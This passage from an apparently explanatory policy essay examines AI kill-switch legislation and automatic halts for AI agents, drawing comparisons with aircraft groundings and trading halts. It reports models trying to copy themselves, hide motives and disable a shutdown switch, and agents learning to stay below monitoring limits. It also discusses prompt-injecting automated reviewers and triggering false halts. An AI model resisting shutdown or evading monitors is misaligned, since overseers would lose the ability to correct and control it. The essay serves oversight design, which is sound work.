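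These arrangements don't guarantee a good decision. After a 737 MAX 8 crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive that changed the flight manual but let the aircraft keep flying. A second MAX 8 crashed in Ethiopia the following March, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. The FAA grounded the type three days later, after most other regulators had done so.

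### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would create a comparable power over AI. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before he joins the House Democratic leadership in January.

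The bill covers AI systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the system from running, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would act through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, which would have 90 days to write the detailed rules.

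DHS could order a company to take any of these steps once it determined that a covered incident had occurred, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill lists four kinds of incident:

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage
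- it hides an ability, intention or action from monitoring or shutdown mechanisms
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls loss of control

A universal jailbreak that nobody has used would probably not qualify, because DHS may not issue an order based on a risk alone. The state reporting laws have the same gap. An agent hijacked through prompt injection might count as a loss of control, since it pursues the attacker's goal.

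None of the four counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face breach began in a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. DHS could argue that the test ended when the agents broke into another company, and that GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was on sale. A clearer rule would exempt only what happens inside the test environment.

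The bill would give companies 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, far longer than an aircraft manufacturer gets. An order would take effect at once. The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and if DHS did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to court. The bill sets no conditions for lifting an order and no expiry date.

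Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and DHS could also ask the Attorney General to take it to court. The $20 million is about 15 times the daily revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year from its system, but only about 15% of the daily revenue of one that earns $50 billion.

Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, told reporters that no current law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic took two models offline within five hours of receiving Lutnick's letter, so a well-prepared and willing company can do it. The bill would matter more for an unprepared and unwilling company, but it doesn't explicitly require rehearsals like those the stock exchanges hold.

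An AI system might also resist being stopped. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that researchers have caught models trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable a switch. A developer can still cut the power to its own servers, but that would not stop copies running elsewhere, including downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

### Automatic halts for AI agents

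Both research proposals would let software restrict AI systems without waiting for an official. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind start from the possibility that the first AI able to do any task people routinely do will be a group of cooperating agents, none of which could do all those tasks alone. They suggest having agents trade services in a controlled market, partly closed off from the internet, with halts modelled on those of stock exchanges.

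Software would watch for warning signs, such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group taking over unusual amounts of computing power, or agents producing new tools at an unusual rate. It would respond in stages:

1. It makes transactions more expensive or limits how fast particular agents can act.
2. If that isn't enough, it pauses all activity that isn't essential.
3. The halt automatically goes to reviewers for analysis.
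4. Full activity resumes once they have classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

Stopping an agent is harder than stopping trade in a stock, because the agent may have passed parts of its task to other agents, which keep working after it stops. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the market to track every delegated task. They also want a safe way to resume work after an unnecessary halt. They name the warning signs but don't set values for them, and nobody has run a market with these controls.

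In *Governing at Machine Speed*, Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026) propose a checkpoint between a company's AI systems and its data and tools. Software would intercept each action, score its risk, and permit it, change it (for example by removing private data), block it, or pause it for a person to review. It would record every decision in a log designed to reveal tampering. They want each check to take less than a tenth of a second, citing a case in which attackers spread from one computer to others within 27 seconds.

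The proposal describes its design as theoretical and compares it, on paper, with three past incidents. That comparison can't show how the design would handle an unfamiliar incident. Sending cases to human reviewers would also bring back some of the delay. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day and the software passes 0.1% of them to reviewers. At five minutes each, those 1,000 cases would take about 83 hours, which is more than ten people could work in an eight-hour day.

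### What should set off an AI halt?

Stock exchanges can automate trading halts because everyone accepts the number that triggers them, such as a 7% fall in the S&P 500. In contrast, Anthropic and the government argued in June about whether a jailbreak mattered at all. Combining all of an AI system's dangers into a single score would only hide that disagreement.

Automatic rules can still work for narrower, yes-or-no facts, such as whether an agent that should have no internet connection has reached the internet. An operator could automatically halt an agent that had done so and leave people to judge disputed cases, such as how severe a jailbreak is.

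Aviation is a closer comparison for those cases because the FAA grounded the 737-9 on judgement, without a numerical threshold. The FAA's reasoning about shared designs may suit AI even better than aircraft, because every copy of a model has the same parameters, whereas two aircraft of the same type can leave the factory with different bolts. A jailbreak that works on one copy will therefore usually work on other copies with the same safeguards.

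Publishing the limits that trigger a halt could create a magnet effect, in which people who expect a halt hurry to use a jailbreak while it still works. Agents might also learn to stay just below the limits. Tomašev and colleagues would keep details of the monitoring from the agents for this reason. Officials could keep the exact limits secret too, while publishing who can order a halt and how it ends.

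### False halts and attacks on the reviewer

An attacker who can't break a system may still be able to get it switched off. To trigger a trading halt by pushing the S&P 500 down 7%, someone would have to move the prices of many of the largest American companies, but sending a chatbot thousands of requests that look like an attack costs very little. A rival or an extortionist could do this, and a thief could do it during a break-in to disable an AI tool that defenders rely on.

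The exchanges' rules suggest some protections against needless halts. Cboe notes that a single very small order can't put a stock into the state that leads to a pause, and the 15-second wait filters out brief errors. The limit of one 7% halt a day also restricts the damage. If an AI service could halt automatically for 15 minutes only once a day, a prankster could stop it for about 1% of its running time. An attacker might set off that halt and strike afterwards, so a person would have to be on duty to order another.

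A halt that affects everyone should also depend on evidence that is hard to fake. Before suspending a model, reviewers can try a reported jailbreak themselves. This takes longer than counting suspicious requests, but it exposes invented reports. In the meantime, they could suspend the accounts involved.

Attackers can also target an automated reviewer directly. If it is a language model, a prompt injection could make it ignore the danger. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that AI judges would need protection against manipulation and jailbreaks, and want independent bodies to provide the judges. The detectors that Nasr and colleagues broke show how hard that protection is to achieve.

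One answer is to give the automated reviewer some signals that an attacker can't easily rewrite, such as network connections recorded outside the agent's control. Another is to let the reviewer restrict a system but require a person to lift the restriction. An attacker then couldn't end a halt by fooling the reviewer, but one who fooled it into imposing a halt would cause a longer interruption. That tradeoff is reasonable for a tool that can send money, but poor for one that hospital staff need every minute.

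### When people depend on the system

Most investors can wait out a 15-minute trading halt. When the 737-9s stopped flying, airlines cancelled hundreds of flights but could move some passengers to other aircraft. But a company that has built its customer service or security monitoring on one AI model may have nothing to switch to. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises this concern about the Kill Switch Act.

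The bill partly addresses this. An order must be proportionate to the incident, and DHS must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when it writes the rules. DHS must also consider requiring companies to prepare milder measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one ability, or moving users to a backup or an earlier version, but the final rules could leave these measures out.

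The 737-9 order was a partial restriction, since it didn't ground aircraft of the same type that had a working exit door instead of the plug. Similarly, if a prompt injection makes an assistant send private emails to strangers, its developer could switch off sending but still let the assistant read emails and write drafts.

Falling back to a weaker model keeps more of the service running, and Anthropic already does this for single requests that its classifiers block. Moving a whole service to an older model works only if that model supports the same tools and can handle the same load, which the company has to test beforehand. The older model may also have the same flaw, as FAR.AI found with two successive DeepSeek models, so reviewers should try the attack on it before they move everyone to it.
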